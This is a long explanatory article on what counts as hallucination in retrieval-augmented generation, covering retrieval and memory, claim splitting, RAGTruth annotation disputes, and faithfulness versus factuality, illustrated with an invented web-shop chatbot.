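# Hallucination in retrieval-augmented generation: what counts as one, and how reliance on documents differs from reliance on memory

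## How retrieval-augmented generation works and where its answers come from

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique for answering questions with a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting one small piece at a time. Before the model answers, a search component fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. The model can then answer questions about material that was not in its training data, such as a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the default way to adapt a model to knowledge missing from its training.

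A model given documents may still contradict them, add things they do not contain, or give an answer it learned in training. Researchers call some of these failures hallucinations, but the word's meaning has changed. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* that in older work on text generation, the word meant output that was nonsensical or unfaithful to a given source. With general-purpose models, it came to cover factual errors too. An answer can be faithful to its source but factually wrong, or the reverse, so it helps to know how the model produced it.

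### From a document collection to an answer

In an invented example, a web shop in the European Union runs a support chatbot that draws on the shop's help pages. One page contains two sentences: "Laptops may be returned within 21 days of delivery. Items must be in the original box." A customer who wants to return a laptop asks the chatbot about it.

Most of the preparation happens before any customer writes. The shop's software splits the help pages into passages, often called chunks, because a retriever needs units of a workable size. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Splitting at a fixed length is fast and predictable, but Tang and colleagues point out that it can cut a text off mid-thought. On the shop's page, a cut between the two sentences would put the deadline in one passage and the box rule in another, and the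 second passage would no longer show that "items" includes laptops. Developers therefore let neighbouring passages overlap, or use a language model to find where the topic changes.

When the question arrives, a retriever ranks the passages by how well they match it. Keyword methods compare words. They are cheap and work well for product codes and proper names, but a customer who asks "Can I send my notebook back?" shares no word with the page. Dense retrieval handles paraphrase better. One neural network turns each passage *z* into a list of numbers **d**(*z*), another turns the question *x* into a list **q**(*x*), and the retriever of Lewis and colleagues scored the match by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products:

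$$p_\eta(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^\top \mathbf{q}(x)\right)$$

Here η stands for the retriever's learned parameters. The system keeps the *k* best passages, and Lewis and colleagues trained with five or ten. Many current systems run both keyword and dense retrieval, merge the two rankings, and then reorder the result with a slower, more precise model.

The surviving passages go into the prompt next to the question. The *retrieved context* is the document text in the model's input for a given question, and it is usually a tiny part of the collection. The shop may have fifty other pages about returns, but if the retriever missed them, the model answers without seeing them. In the agentic systems that Tang and colleagues review, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, so the retrieved context can build up over several searches, or stay empty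 if the model never searches.

Then the model writes. It produces the answer as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token depends on everything before it:

$$p(y \mid x, z) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

In this formula *x* is the question, *z* the retrieved context, *y*ᵢ the token now due, and *y*₁:ᵢ₋₁ the answer so far. The letter θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed. (The 2020 system computed such probabilities for each passage separately and averaged them, giving more weight to passages with a higher retrieval score. The common practice now is to put all the passages into one prompt.)

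### Why memory stays active

The weights also hold the model's own knowledge. Huang and colleagues explain that a model learns facts about the world, along with grammar, by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text during pre-training. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, uses the standard name for this knowledge, *parametric knowledge*, or memory for short. It stops growing when training ends, and it can be incomplete, outdated or wrong.

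Documents cannot simply replace the model's memory, because θ appears in every factor of the formula. The model reads the passages with the same weights that hold its facts, and no setting turns off the facts while keeping the reading. Adding *z* shifts the probabilities of the next token, sometimes enormously, but every one of them still depends on memory.

Lewis and colleagues found an example of a system drawing on both retrieved documents and memory in a single sentence. They had the system write a quiz clue whose answer was "Hemingway" and tracked how much weight it gave each of five retrieved passages at each token. When the system produced the word "Sun", a passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* dominated. After that word, the weights became more even. The researchers then gave the opening "The Sun" to the same kind of language model without any documents, and it completed the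 title. So the document seems to have prompted the title and memory to have finished it. This is one example, but it is hard to see how anyone could attribute that sentence to the documents alone or to memory alone.

Their larger tests show that the balance between documents and memory varies with the question. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of those answers may not have come from memory, since a passage can hold clues without containing the answer. In another test, the system relied almost entirely on the documents. They asked it who held 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. It named the right person about 70% of the time with Wikipedia from the matching year, but at most 12% of the time with Wikipedia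 from the wrong year.

Newer models follow documents even more readily, at least when nothing else in the conversation contradicts them. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave models a one-sentence document with a wrong answer to a factual question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the conversation already included the model's own earlier answer, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In that condition, all five models tested resisted the document more when the subject was more famous, whereas with the document alone, fame made little difference for four of the five. Frequent exposure to a fact in training would produce this pattern, but it is not obvious that merely repeating the earlier answer from the prompt would.

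A model's internal state also gives some evidence of where its answers come from. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, estimated how much memory and the supplied documents each contributed to Llama-3.1-8B's answers. By their estimate, memory's average share was about half whether or not human annotators had marked the answers as containing hallucinations (0.54 if they had, 0.51 if not). These figures depend on the assumption that two directions in the model's internal state capture the two sources.

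Some questions need both the retrieved context and the model's memory, and Islam and colleagues call these cases complementary. If the shop's customer asks how the return period compares with the legal minimum, the chatbot might reply, "Your 21 days are a week more than EU law requires." The 21 days come from the help page, but the legal minimum comes from memory, because the page contains nothing about the law.

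### Splitting an answer into claims

Judging that reply as a whole would hide the difference between its parts, so evaluators split answers into *claims*, statements that a checker can judge one at a time. The reply contains at least two claims: the shop allows 21 days, and EU law requires 14.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, set out requirements for splitting a text into claims. If the text is true, every claim taken from it must also be true, a condition called entailment. The claims must also cover everything verifiable in the text, and each must keep its meaning when it stands alone. Metropolitansky and Larson leave out the common requirement that claims be as small as possible, because there is no clear point at which to stop dividing them. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides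 into one claim per state, but someone could go on to extract "California exists".

Any score that counts claims depends on how answers are split into claims. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) ran three splitting methods on the same 200 long answers, using the same language model. One method produced 5,198 claims and another 10,686. A hallucination rate of 5% of claims can therefore mean rather different things under different methods.

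A splitter can cause serious errors by dropping small words such as "probably" or "usually". Suppose the chatbot writes "Return postage is probably free", and the splitter turns this into "Return postage is free". The first sentence can be reasonable while the second is false, so the split breaks the entailment condition, and the checker judges a claim that the chatbot never made. Dropping a word can also make a faithful answer look like a hallucination. If a document states that refunds *usually* arrive within five days and the answer repeats this, a splitter that drops "usually" leaves a claim that the document does not support, and the splitter's error is counted in the chatbot's score.

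Qualifiers of time, place and topic need the same care. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supported government regulations. The shortened claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker might find evidence that Smith opposes health care regulation and mark the claim false, even though that evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence.

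Keeping every qualifier inside one long claim also means that one wrong detail can fail the whole claim. In Liu and colleagues' example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments," an all-or-nothing check gives the sentence zero even if only the year is wrong. Their method stores the population figure as a core statement and the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers. Each of the three is worth one point, so a wrong year loses only one. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, this brought the scores somewhat closer to human judgments. With the largest Qwen model tested, the average error was 0.082, compared with 0.092 when a statement and its qualifiers counted as one unit.

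Splitting an answer into separate claims does not always help, however. When Liu and colleagues checked short claims against evidence already at hand, the two Qwen models in their main results did better on the unsplit claim, by 0.3 and 4.1 points of F1, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. Splitting is more useful for long answers, which tend to mix statements that deserve different verdicts.

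### Five claims about a laptop

The web shop needs a few more facts. Its help page is out of date in one respect: the shop has since dropped the box rule, but the old text is still in the collection and the retriever still finds it. The 21-day period stands. Customers pay for return postage, and the shop tells them so before they buy. Asked about returning a laptop, with the two sentences from the help page as its retrieved context, the chatbot might make any of these claims:

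1. You have 21 days to return the laptop.
2. You have 30 days to return it.
3. EU law gives online buyers at least 14 days.
4. Return postage is free.
5. You need the original box.

The third claim concerns real law. Article 9 of *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) lets consumers withdraw from an online purchase without giving a reason within 14 days of taking possession of the goods. The European Union's *Returns* page, last checked in April 2026, gives the same period. The exceptions include goods made to order and purchases from private individuals, but not an ordinary laptop from a shop. The directive also bears on the fourth claim, because a buyer who withdraws pays the direct cost of sending the goods back unless the trader has agreed to pay it or failed to say that the buyer must. This is why the invented shop mentions the cost.

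Each of the five claims raises three questions: whether it is supported, whether it is true, and where it came from. A claim is supported if it follows from the retrieved context, which anyone can judge from the two sentences of the help page without knowing anything else about the shop. The help page isn't enough to judge whether a claim is true, because part of it is out of date, and checking the third claim requires reading the directive. A claim may have come from the page, the model's memory, or both. Neither comparing it with the page nor checking it against the world can determine which, because a model can state exactly what a document contains and still have drawn it from memory.

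## Contradicted claims and unverifiable claims

The shop's help page supports two of the chatbot's five claims about the laptop, the 21-day period and the box rule. It rules out the 30-day period, so that claim is *contradicted*. It doesn't mention EU law or the cost of postage, so the claims about them are *unverifiable*, meaning that the page neither supports nor contradicts them. Researchers who define hallucination by the source treat both contradicted and unverifiable claims as hallucinations, whether or not the claims are true.

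Sorting claims this way is difficult. When annotators rechecked 408 answers from a widely used collection, they marked 865 passages as hallucinated, whereas the original annotators had marked 86. Some of the extra passages are clear errors that the original annotators missed. Others probably reflect a stricter view of what a document supports.

### From detached translations to unsupported words

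*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the use of "hallucination" in computing to computer vision, where it had a favourable meaning and referred to useful techniques such as sharpening an image or filling in its missing parts. In machine translation it came to mean a serious failure. Most researchers in that field called a translation a hallucination when it had no connection to the source. In one of the survey's examples, the translation of a German sentence about the need for more rigorous controls began "Blood alone moves the wheel of history". By that standard, getting a name wrong was an ordinary mistake, though some researchers later applied the word to small errors too, such as "Jerry" for "Mike".

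Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, defined a hallucinated summary as one containing any text, even a single word, that the document does not support. They exempted paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document. Three trained annotators read five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four written by language models and one by the article's journalist. For each model, between 73% and 79% of the summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators had marked as hallucinated.

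Under this definition, 77% of the journalists' sentences also contained hallucinations. The BBC sentences were introductions to the articles, and their writers often included details that the rest of the article did not repeat. The figure therefore doesn't show that the journalists made things up. The definition treats a hallucination as a mismatch between two texts, so a well-informed writer can produce one as easily as a bad model can.

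Maynez and colleagues also distinguished *intrinsic* from *extrinsic* hallucinations, and researchers still use the distinction. In their version, an intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, and an extrinsic one adds material that is not in it. Ji and colleagues define the terms differently. For them, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary gives 2021 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved and the source gives 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the source can neither confirm nor refute. Their example is a summary that mentions clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine in China, when the source mentions trials but not China.

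The two versions often agree, but they classify some examples from the 2020 paper differently. One BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Sadiq Khan. A model described Khan as a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues classed the error as intrinsic because all of those words have a basis in the article. But they also noted that the article did not show whether Khan had ever been mayor, which would make the claim extrinsic in the survey's sense. Another model called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith". They classed this error as extrinsic because the name Nigel appears nowhere in the article, but it looks like a contradiction, since the article gives his name as Zac.

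Recent work tends to follow the survey. For example, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) defines intrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with the context and extrinsic ones as unverifiable from it. A rate of "intrinsic hallucination" still means little unless the reader knows which definition the researchers used, so "contradicted" and "unverifiable" are safer terms.

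### Three labels and a strict rule

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, give a formal version for retrieval-augmented generation. Let *C* be the retrieved context and *A* an answer that consists of *n* claims. Each claim gets one label *y*ᵢ: entailed (Ent), contradicted (Con) or not in context (Nic). The answer is hallucinated if at least one claim has a label other than "entailed":

$$\text{hallucinated}(A, C) \iff \exists\, i \in \{1, \dots, n\} : y_i \in \{\text{Con}, \text{Nic}\}$$

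The labels come from natural language inference, a task in which a program decides whether one text follows from another. A text contradicts a claim if the claim must be false whenever the text is true. A claim that neither follows from the text nor contradicts it is not in context.

A claim can follow from the context as a whole without following from any one sentence. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a company's documents state that only free-trial customers can get an extension, that only new users with verified identities are eligible, and that eligible users may request one extension of seven days. An answer states that verified new users can extend the free trial once by seven days. This follows only from the three sentences together, so a checker that reads the documents a few lines at a time could wrongly label it "not in context". The same answer also includes a claim about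 priority email support, which appears nowhere in the documents, and that one claim is enough for the whole answer to count as hallucinated.

An answer counts as hallucinated if even one of its claims is unsupported, so long answers fail more often than short ones. If every claim independently had a 5% chance of lacking support, 23% of answers with five claims would count as hallucinated, and 64% of answers with twenty, even though the individual claims would be equally reliable. Comparing two models by their share of hallucinated answers therefore favours the one that writes shorter answers, unless the researchers also report errors per claim or per hundred words.

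The three labels also work only when the context is consistent. If one of the shop's pages gave 21 days and another gave 30, the context would both entail and contradict the claim that customers have 21 days. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, avoided the problem by removing self-contradictory documents from their data. A deployed system can't do this, and Yu and colleagues report that their checker sometimes flags faithful answers when the retrieved passages conflict.

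### What RAGTruth's annotators marked

Many of the figures in this field come from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 17,790 answers from six language models of 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Each model received 2,965 inputs of three kinds. Some were everyday questions, each with three web passages. Others were records of restaurants and bars from the review site Yelp, which the models had to turn into an overview. These records had fields such as parking and reservations, and up to three customer reviews. The rest were news articles to summarize.

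Two annotators read each answer next to its source and marked the exact words, or *spans*, that they considered hallucinated. Where they differed considerably, there was a third review. The annotators had degrees in English, communications or similar subjects. They sorted the spans into four types, two for contradicted text ("conflict") and two for unverifiable text ("baseless information"):

| Type | What the source contains | What the model wrote |
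|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | The restaurant does not take reservations | It takes reservations |
| Subtle conflict | The restaurant is always crowded | It is in a crowded area |
| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeout | It offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | A recipe tells the cook to stir in onions | Stir in cooked onions |

The distinction between evident and subtle is rather loose. In another published example, a customer praised a restaurant's "amazing happy hour", and the model wrote that it ran daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. Niu and colleagues list this as subtle, but made-up hours seem at least as blatant as a made-up delivery service, and someone who relied on them could turn up at the wrong time.

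The annotators found at least one hallucination in 43.1% of the answers. Baseless information was considerably more common than conflict, especially in answers to questions. The hallucination rate was 68.6% for the restaurant overviews but about 30% for both the summaries and the answers to questions. GPT-4 had hallucinations in 14% of its answers and Mistral 7B in 66%. All six models are now old, so these rates don't describe current models, but researchers still use the answers and their labels to test detectors.

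The two annotators agreed on whether there was any hallucination for 91.8% of answers, and they agreed on 78.8% of spans. This agreement doesn't show that their labels were correct, because two annotators who both miss a wrong number still agree.

When Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+, a newer benchmark with much longer documents, some over 90,000 characters, they measured their annotators' accuracy as well as their agreement. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. When two of them agreed, the shared label was right 89% of the time. The team responded by collecting up to six judgments per sentence and dropping the least reliable annotators. RAGTruth's annotators may well have done better because its sources are far shorter, but its agreement figures don't measure how many hallucinations both annotators missed.

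### Where support ends

Most disputes over labels are about what it takes for a document to support a claim. A copied sentence is obviously supported, and everyone accepts paraphrase in principle, but paraphrases are harder to judge. In one RAGTruth case, a passage recommended weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy for good 3D ultrasound pictures and said the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model advised going between weeks 20 and 32 "for the best pictures". The annotators called this an evident conflict. They were strictly right, because the model applied "best" to the range given for good pictures, though many readers would have accepted the answer.

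A document also conveys things that its words do not strictly state. "Laptops may be returned within 21 days" does not literally forbid a return on day 25, so a very literal checker could label the 30-day claim unverifiable instead of contradicted. But any customer would understand that the right to return a laptop ends after 21 days. Ding and colleagues treat knowledge of the language, including how people normally use and understand sentences, as part of every document. Under that rule, the page contradicts the 30-day claim.

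#### Arithmetic

Suppose the customer mentions that the laptop arrived on 3 March, and the chatbot replies that the last day for returning it is 24 March. The chatbot has only added the return period to the arrival date, and it would be unreasonable to call that a hallucination. But the arrival date comes from the customer's question, and the formal definition admits only the retrieved context as evidence. In practice, Yu and colleagues show their checking model the question too.

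Rounded figures are harder to judge. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document with the figure 1000.3 and a claim that puts it at 1000. Whether the document supports the claim depends on how much precision the reader needs, which the document may not indicate.

Some calculations need a number that isn't in the document. One article mentioned that the Booker Prize was in its 46th year, and a model's summary called it the 2014 prize. To check the year, a reader has to know when the prize began. The annotators of FaithBench, an earlier benchmark, had all accepted the sentence as consistent with the article, but Ding and colleagues relabelled it as dependent on outside knowledge.

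#### Common sense

Tay (2025), in *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?*, tested common-sense inference in NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions from a user's documents. The only document was one sentence stating that Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1995. When asked whether Lee was born before 1959, NotebookLM did not conclude that he was. Tay then removed any doubt about the inference by specifying that Lee took office on 1 January 1959 and asking whether he could have been born after 2 January. NotebookLM failed again, while GPT-4o answered correctly.

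The same caution helped with a different document, the abstract of a study on how often gender-related concepts turned up in search results. Several tools concluded that one search method would return more papers by male authors, although the study had not looked at authors at all. NotebookLM was one of the few that did not. These are one person's informal trials, but they illustrate how a system that never goes beyond the words of its sources avoids bad inferences but also misses good ones.

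Even the airtight case relies on a fact the document doesn't state, that nobody takes office before being born. If claims counted as supported only when they followed from the document's words alone, hardly any useful answer would qualify. People who label claims therefore allow some background knowledge, and they have to decide how much.

RAGTruth is inconsistent about whether inferences from the source count as baseless. Its definition of subtle baseless information includes text that adds "inferred details", such as the cooked onions. But the prompt that Niu and colleagues wrote for detectors defines baseless information as information that is neither supported by the source nor inferable from it. A detector that follows the prompt could reasonably accept the cooked onions and then be marked wrong for disagreeing with the annotators.

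#### Generalization and certainty

The help page supports "Laptops may be returned within 21 days" but not "Anything may be returned within 21 days". The shop may well have one rule for all goods, but the page does not establish that. Models often make small extensions like this, which are easy to miss because every word seems to have a basis in the source.

Similarly, a summary can make a claim sound more certain than the document does. A news article may report that someone has alleged a fraud, and the summary may state that the fraud happened. Ding and colleagues allow a summary to repeat a statement as fact if the document names its source, but require it to keep the uncertainty if the source is anonymous. This rule makes labelling more consistent, but it is lenient, because a summary could present a named politician's accusation as fact and still count as faithful.

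#### An empty field read as "no"

Some restaurant records in RAGTruth had empty fields, such as the one for outdoor seating. The models often wrote that these restaurants had no outdoor seating. Niu and colleagues labeled such statements as evident baseless information, because the data normally used an explicit "False" or "No" for a negative. They also tagged the statements separately so that other researchers could classify them differently.

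This one decision accounts for 1,642 of the 14,289 spans in the collection, or 11.5%, and it affects some models far more than others. GPT-4's restaurant overviews contained 354 hallucinated spans and GPT-3.5's contained 384. But 209 of GPT-4's spans came from empty fields, compared with 69 of GPT-3.5's. Without those spans, GPT-4 has 145 and GPT-3.5 has 315, so GPT-3.5's count goes from slightly higher than GPT-4's to more than twice as high.

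#### Sentences with two readings

Sometimes the label depends on how the wording is read. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) defines a summary as ambiguous if some plausible readings make it faithful and others make it unfaithful. The document can be ambiguous too. Ding and colleagues cite an article in which Turkey insisted that a Russian jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace". In a model's summary, Turkey complained about *Syrian* airspace. If "its" refers to Turkey, the article contradicts the summary. Ding and colleagues thought the word allowed another reading, so they recorded both labels.

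#### A label for outside knowledge

To keep such disputes from disappearing into a yes-or-no label, Ding and colleagues added a category called *Out-Dependent*. Let *D* be the document, *E* true knowledge about the world and *s* a sentence. The sentence is Out-Dependent if the document alone does not entail it but the document and the outside knowledge together do:

$$D \nvDash s \quad \text{and} \quad D \cup E \vDash s$$

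In the main example, an article mentioned that Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A summary of the article credited him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. Readers who know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket will see this as a paraphrase, while others will see an unsupported claim.

Two graduate students labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by several models, and had to cite a reliable web page whenever they used the new label, Out-Dependent. They judged 74% of the sentences faithful, 15% unfaithful and about 9% Out-Dependent. So the hallucination rate is 15% if we accept outside knowledge and about 24% if we don't. The gap was wider for GPT-5, with 6% of its sentences unfaithful and another 16% either Out-Dependent or ambiguous.

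The Out-Dependent category is useful, but it covers two different kinds of claim. In the golf example, outside knowledge helps the reader understand the document. The chatbot's claim that EU law gives buyers 14 days would also be Out-Dependent, but the document contributes nothing to it. An auditor who wants every statement to have a basis in the shop's pages would probably accept a claim like the one in the golf example and object to the one about EU law.

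### Counting again

A second group of annotators arrived at very different numbers from the first, as we would expect if the line is this hard to draw. In 2025, the company Blue Guardrails published RAGTruth++, which relabeled 408 of RAGTruth's summaries and answers to questions. According to Yu and colleagues, two annotators reviewed each answer independently. The number of hallucinated spans rose from 86 to 865.

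That tenfold increase is less representative of RAGTruth as a whole than it seems, because the subset's unusually low original count inflates the ratio. The original annotators had marked about 0.2 spans per answer in this subset, compared with an average of about 0.4 across all summaries and answers to questions. Still, the new figure of 2.1 spans per answer is about five times that original average, which the subset's low starting count cannot explain.

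Yu and colleagues then relabelled a larger part of the collection, 2,675 answers from all three tasks, and called the result RAGTruth-Enhance. Rereading every answer would have taken too long, so they had a language model check the existing labels and kept the labels that matched its output. For the other 1,546 answers (58%), two of the researchers reviewed each answer independently and settled their differences by discussion, leaving fewer than 0.5% of these cases unresolved.

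After the review, the number of answers marked as containing a hallucination was 1.68 times as high, and the number of hallucinated spans was 3.1 times as high. The reviewers marked at least one span in 676 answers where the original annotators had marked none. If no answers moved in the other direction, these figures imply that the share of answers marked as hallucinated rose from roughly 37% to 62%.

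A language model read the cases first, and people reviewed only those where it disagreed with the original label. If the model and the original annotators had both missed an error, nobody would normally have found it. The researchers checked a random 70 of the cases where the model agreed with the label and found that over 98% were right, but a sample of 70 could easily miss an error rate of several percent among the 1,129 cases they left alone. A more serious worry is that the reviewers knew the model had disagreed with every label they were reviewing, which may have encouraged them to side with it in borderline cases. They had also developed a detector that they went on to test on the new labels.

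Seo and colleagues used a similar procedure and got a different result. They collected 1,749 statements from 14 benchmarks, including RAGTruth, and asked four language models whether the source supported each one. They kept the statements on which at least one model disagreed with the human label, then used further models to discard those where the disagreement was poorly reasoned. Two people reviewed each of the remaining 344 statements and at first agreed on only 52.4% of them. In the end, the reviewers judged the original label wrong for 117 statements and the models' objections mistaken for 68, and they considered the other 159 ambiguous.

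Outside knowledge was the main problem in only 20.1% of the ambiguous statements. Incomplete or indirect information in the document was more common, at 37.7%. For instance, a document may give only a surname where the claim gives the full name. Vague or ambiguous wording accounted for 29.6% and numerical precision for 10.1%.

Seo and colleagues did not find many missed hallucinations. After review, their sample from RAGTruth went from 50 supported and 50 unsupported statements to 50 supported, 43 unsupported and 7 ambiguous. Across all 14 benchmarks, supported statements rose slightly, from 872 to 897, and unsupported ones fell from 869 to 693. These results can't be compared directly with RAGTruth-Enhance, because Seo and colleagues deliberately balanced their sample and excluded many statements that were unclear on their own. Their reviewers could also label a doubtful statement ambiguous,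 which was not an option among the three labels in RAGTruth-Enhance. A fair number of the new hallucinations in RAGTruth-Enhance would probably have been labelled ambiguous under their scheme.

The breakdown of the 3,540 added spans points the same way. Yu and colleagues sorted them into four recurring kinds and a remainder, and published one example of each kind:

| Kind of error | Added spans | Share | Example |
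|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalization | 1,367 | 38.6% | The source calls Turkey the easiest place from which to enter Syria; the answer calls it a common route |
| Numeric or logic inconsistency | 900 | 25.4% | 95 passengers and 5 crew fell ill; the answer has 100 passengers and 5 crew |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 | 17.5% | The source weighs whether a fraternity could sue for defamation; the answer treats the matter as settled |
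| Prior-knowledge interference | 286 | 8.1% | The plaintiff in the source is "Joe Doe"; the answer has "John Doe" |
| Other | 366 | 10.3% | |

The passenger count is wrong whatever view one takes of background knowledge. If the rest of that group is similar, about a quarter of the added spans are errors that the original annotators should have caught. Another 56% are generalizations and overconfident inferences, on which careful readers can differ. The defamation example is a clear error, because the answer also reversed part of the source's legal reasoning. The "common route" example is much less clear, because the easiest place from which to enter a country is quite likely to be a common route into it, though the source does not state this.

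"Prior-knowledge interference" differs from the other kinds because it is defined by a cause. The annotators had only the source and the answer, from which they inferred that the model's memory had supplied the wrong words. For "John Doe" that is a good guess, since it is the standard placeholder name in American law and must be very common in training data, but a copying error would produce the same words. The annotators could also miss words that did come from memory. The model may have drawn on news reports that Turkey was a common route to Syria, yet that span counts as a generalization. The 8.1% figure is therefore the share of added spans that *looked* to the annotators as if they came from memory, and the true share could be much higher or lower.

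## Supported by the documents versus true in the world

The annotators who relabelled RAGTruth compared each answer with its source, without needing to know whether the source was right. But a customer about to return a laptop mostly wants to know whether the answer is right. Researchers therefore distinguish *faithfulness* from *factuality*. An answer is faithful if the retrieved context supports all of its claims, and factual if all of its claims are true in the world.

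The chatbot's five claims about the laptop cover every combination:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the help page | You have 21 days to return it | You need the original box (the shop has dropped this rule) |
| Not supported by the help page | EU law gives online buyers at least 14 days | You have 30 days to return it; return postage is free |

A true claim can also contradict the documents. In *FaithBench*, a collection of summaries that are hard to judge, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of a passage that says water has a smell. If a model then writes "water is odorless", they call the claim a hallucination even though it is true.

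Hardly anyone would object to calling the 30-day period or the free postage a hallucination. People disagree about true claims that the documents don't support and false claims that the documents do support.

### The case for flagging true claims

Niu and colleagues counted unsupported statements in RAGTruth as hallucinations even when they might be true. The argument for doing so begins with an agreement about authority. The shop set up its chatbot to answer from the help pages, and customers expect it to do that. RAGTruth's prompts made the agreement explicit for two of the three tasks: the models had to answer questions strictly from the three passages, and to describe restaurants only from the data provided. A model that adds something from memory has broken the instruction, whether or not it is right. (The prompt for news summaries only asked for a summary of a certain length, so there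 the agreement is implicit.)

The argument also depends on what the reader can check. A customer who doubts the 21 days can find them on the help page, but one who doubts the 14 days has to look up the law or take the chatbot's word for it, because the page doesn't mention them. Without looking further, this customer can't tell the true claim about EU law from the false claim about postage.

The remaining premise is that a model's memory is unreliable for details. Niu and colleagues observe that models are relatively likely to get detailed facts wrong, partly because what they learned in training can be outdated. Their examples include the name of a local officer and whether a restaurant takes credit cards.

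If these premises hold, it makes sense to flag every unsupported claim, because neither the reader nor a checker with only the documents can tell which ones are true. The risk that the claim about EU law is false can justify leaving it out of the answer or marking it for review, but doesn't show that it misled anyone. The premises can also fail in particular cases. For example, a customer who asks how the shop's return period compares with the legal minimum has not agreed to hear only what is on the help page.

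Niu and colleagues tagged spans "implicit_true" if the documents did not support them but they might still be true, so that other researchers could leave them out. The tag applies to 1,928 of the 14,289 hallucinated spans in RAGTruth (13.5%). It is much more common in answers to questions (846 of 2,927 spans, or 29%) than in restaurant overviews (10%) or summaries (8%). Researchers studying question answering can therefore remove more than a quarter of the hallucinated spans by changing the definition. Because the tagged spans are only possibly true, these counts do not measure how often the models' memory was right.

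Ignoring unverifiable claims can make retrieval appear to reduce faithfulness. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used an evaluation tool that lowers the faithfulness score only for contradicted claims. Systems with documents scored between 0.893 and 0.902. The same model without documents scored 0.978 because there was nothing for it to contradict, a result the paper rightly calls an artifact.

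### The case against

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that the strict practice mislabels correct statements, and that a statement from outside the retrieved context is a hallucination only if it is false. This is easy to accept for a question in their dataset such as "How does solar power generate electricity?", because three Wikipedia passages will leave out plenty that a model can state correctly from memory.

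To measure how much the two definitions differ, they collected long answers to 76 questions from four small models, split the answers into claims, and had GPT-4o with web search label each claim for support and for truth. People then rechecked every claim that GPT-4o had not labelled true. Of the 1,782 claims from Llama 3B, 91.0% were true, but 62.6% were unsupported. Even if every claim that was not true was also unsupported, more than half of all the claims were both true and unsupported. If a detector had flagged exactly the unsupported claims, at least 85% of the claims it flagged would have been true.

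These figures do not describe an ordinary system, because the prompt called for an equal number of details from the passages and from the model's own knowledge. The researchers had effectively requested the unsupported claims. The truth labels also contain errors. In a random sample, GPT-4o's "true" labels were right about 90% of the time, and nobody rechecked the rest. At that rate, roughly 140 of Llama 3B's claims kept the label "true" when a person would have called them false or unverifiable, more than the hundred or so that ended up labeled "false". With those labels corrected, most of the unsupported claims would still be true, but the model's memory would look much less reliable.

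### Estimating truth with and without the documents

The method that Fadeeva and colleagues propose, FRANQ, estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up. It first estimates whether the retrieved passages support the claim, and then uses a different measure of the model's uncertainty in each case:

$$\text{FRANQ}(c) = w \, u_{\text{sup}} + (1 - w) \, u_{\text{unsup}}$$

Here *c* is the claim and *w* is the estimated probability that the passages support it. AlignScore, a small model trained to judge whether one text is consistent with another, produces this estimate. $u_{\text{sup}}$ is the estimated probability that the claim is true if the passages support it, and $u_{\text{unsup}}$ is the estimated probability that it is true if they don't.

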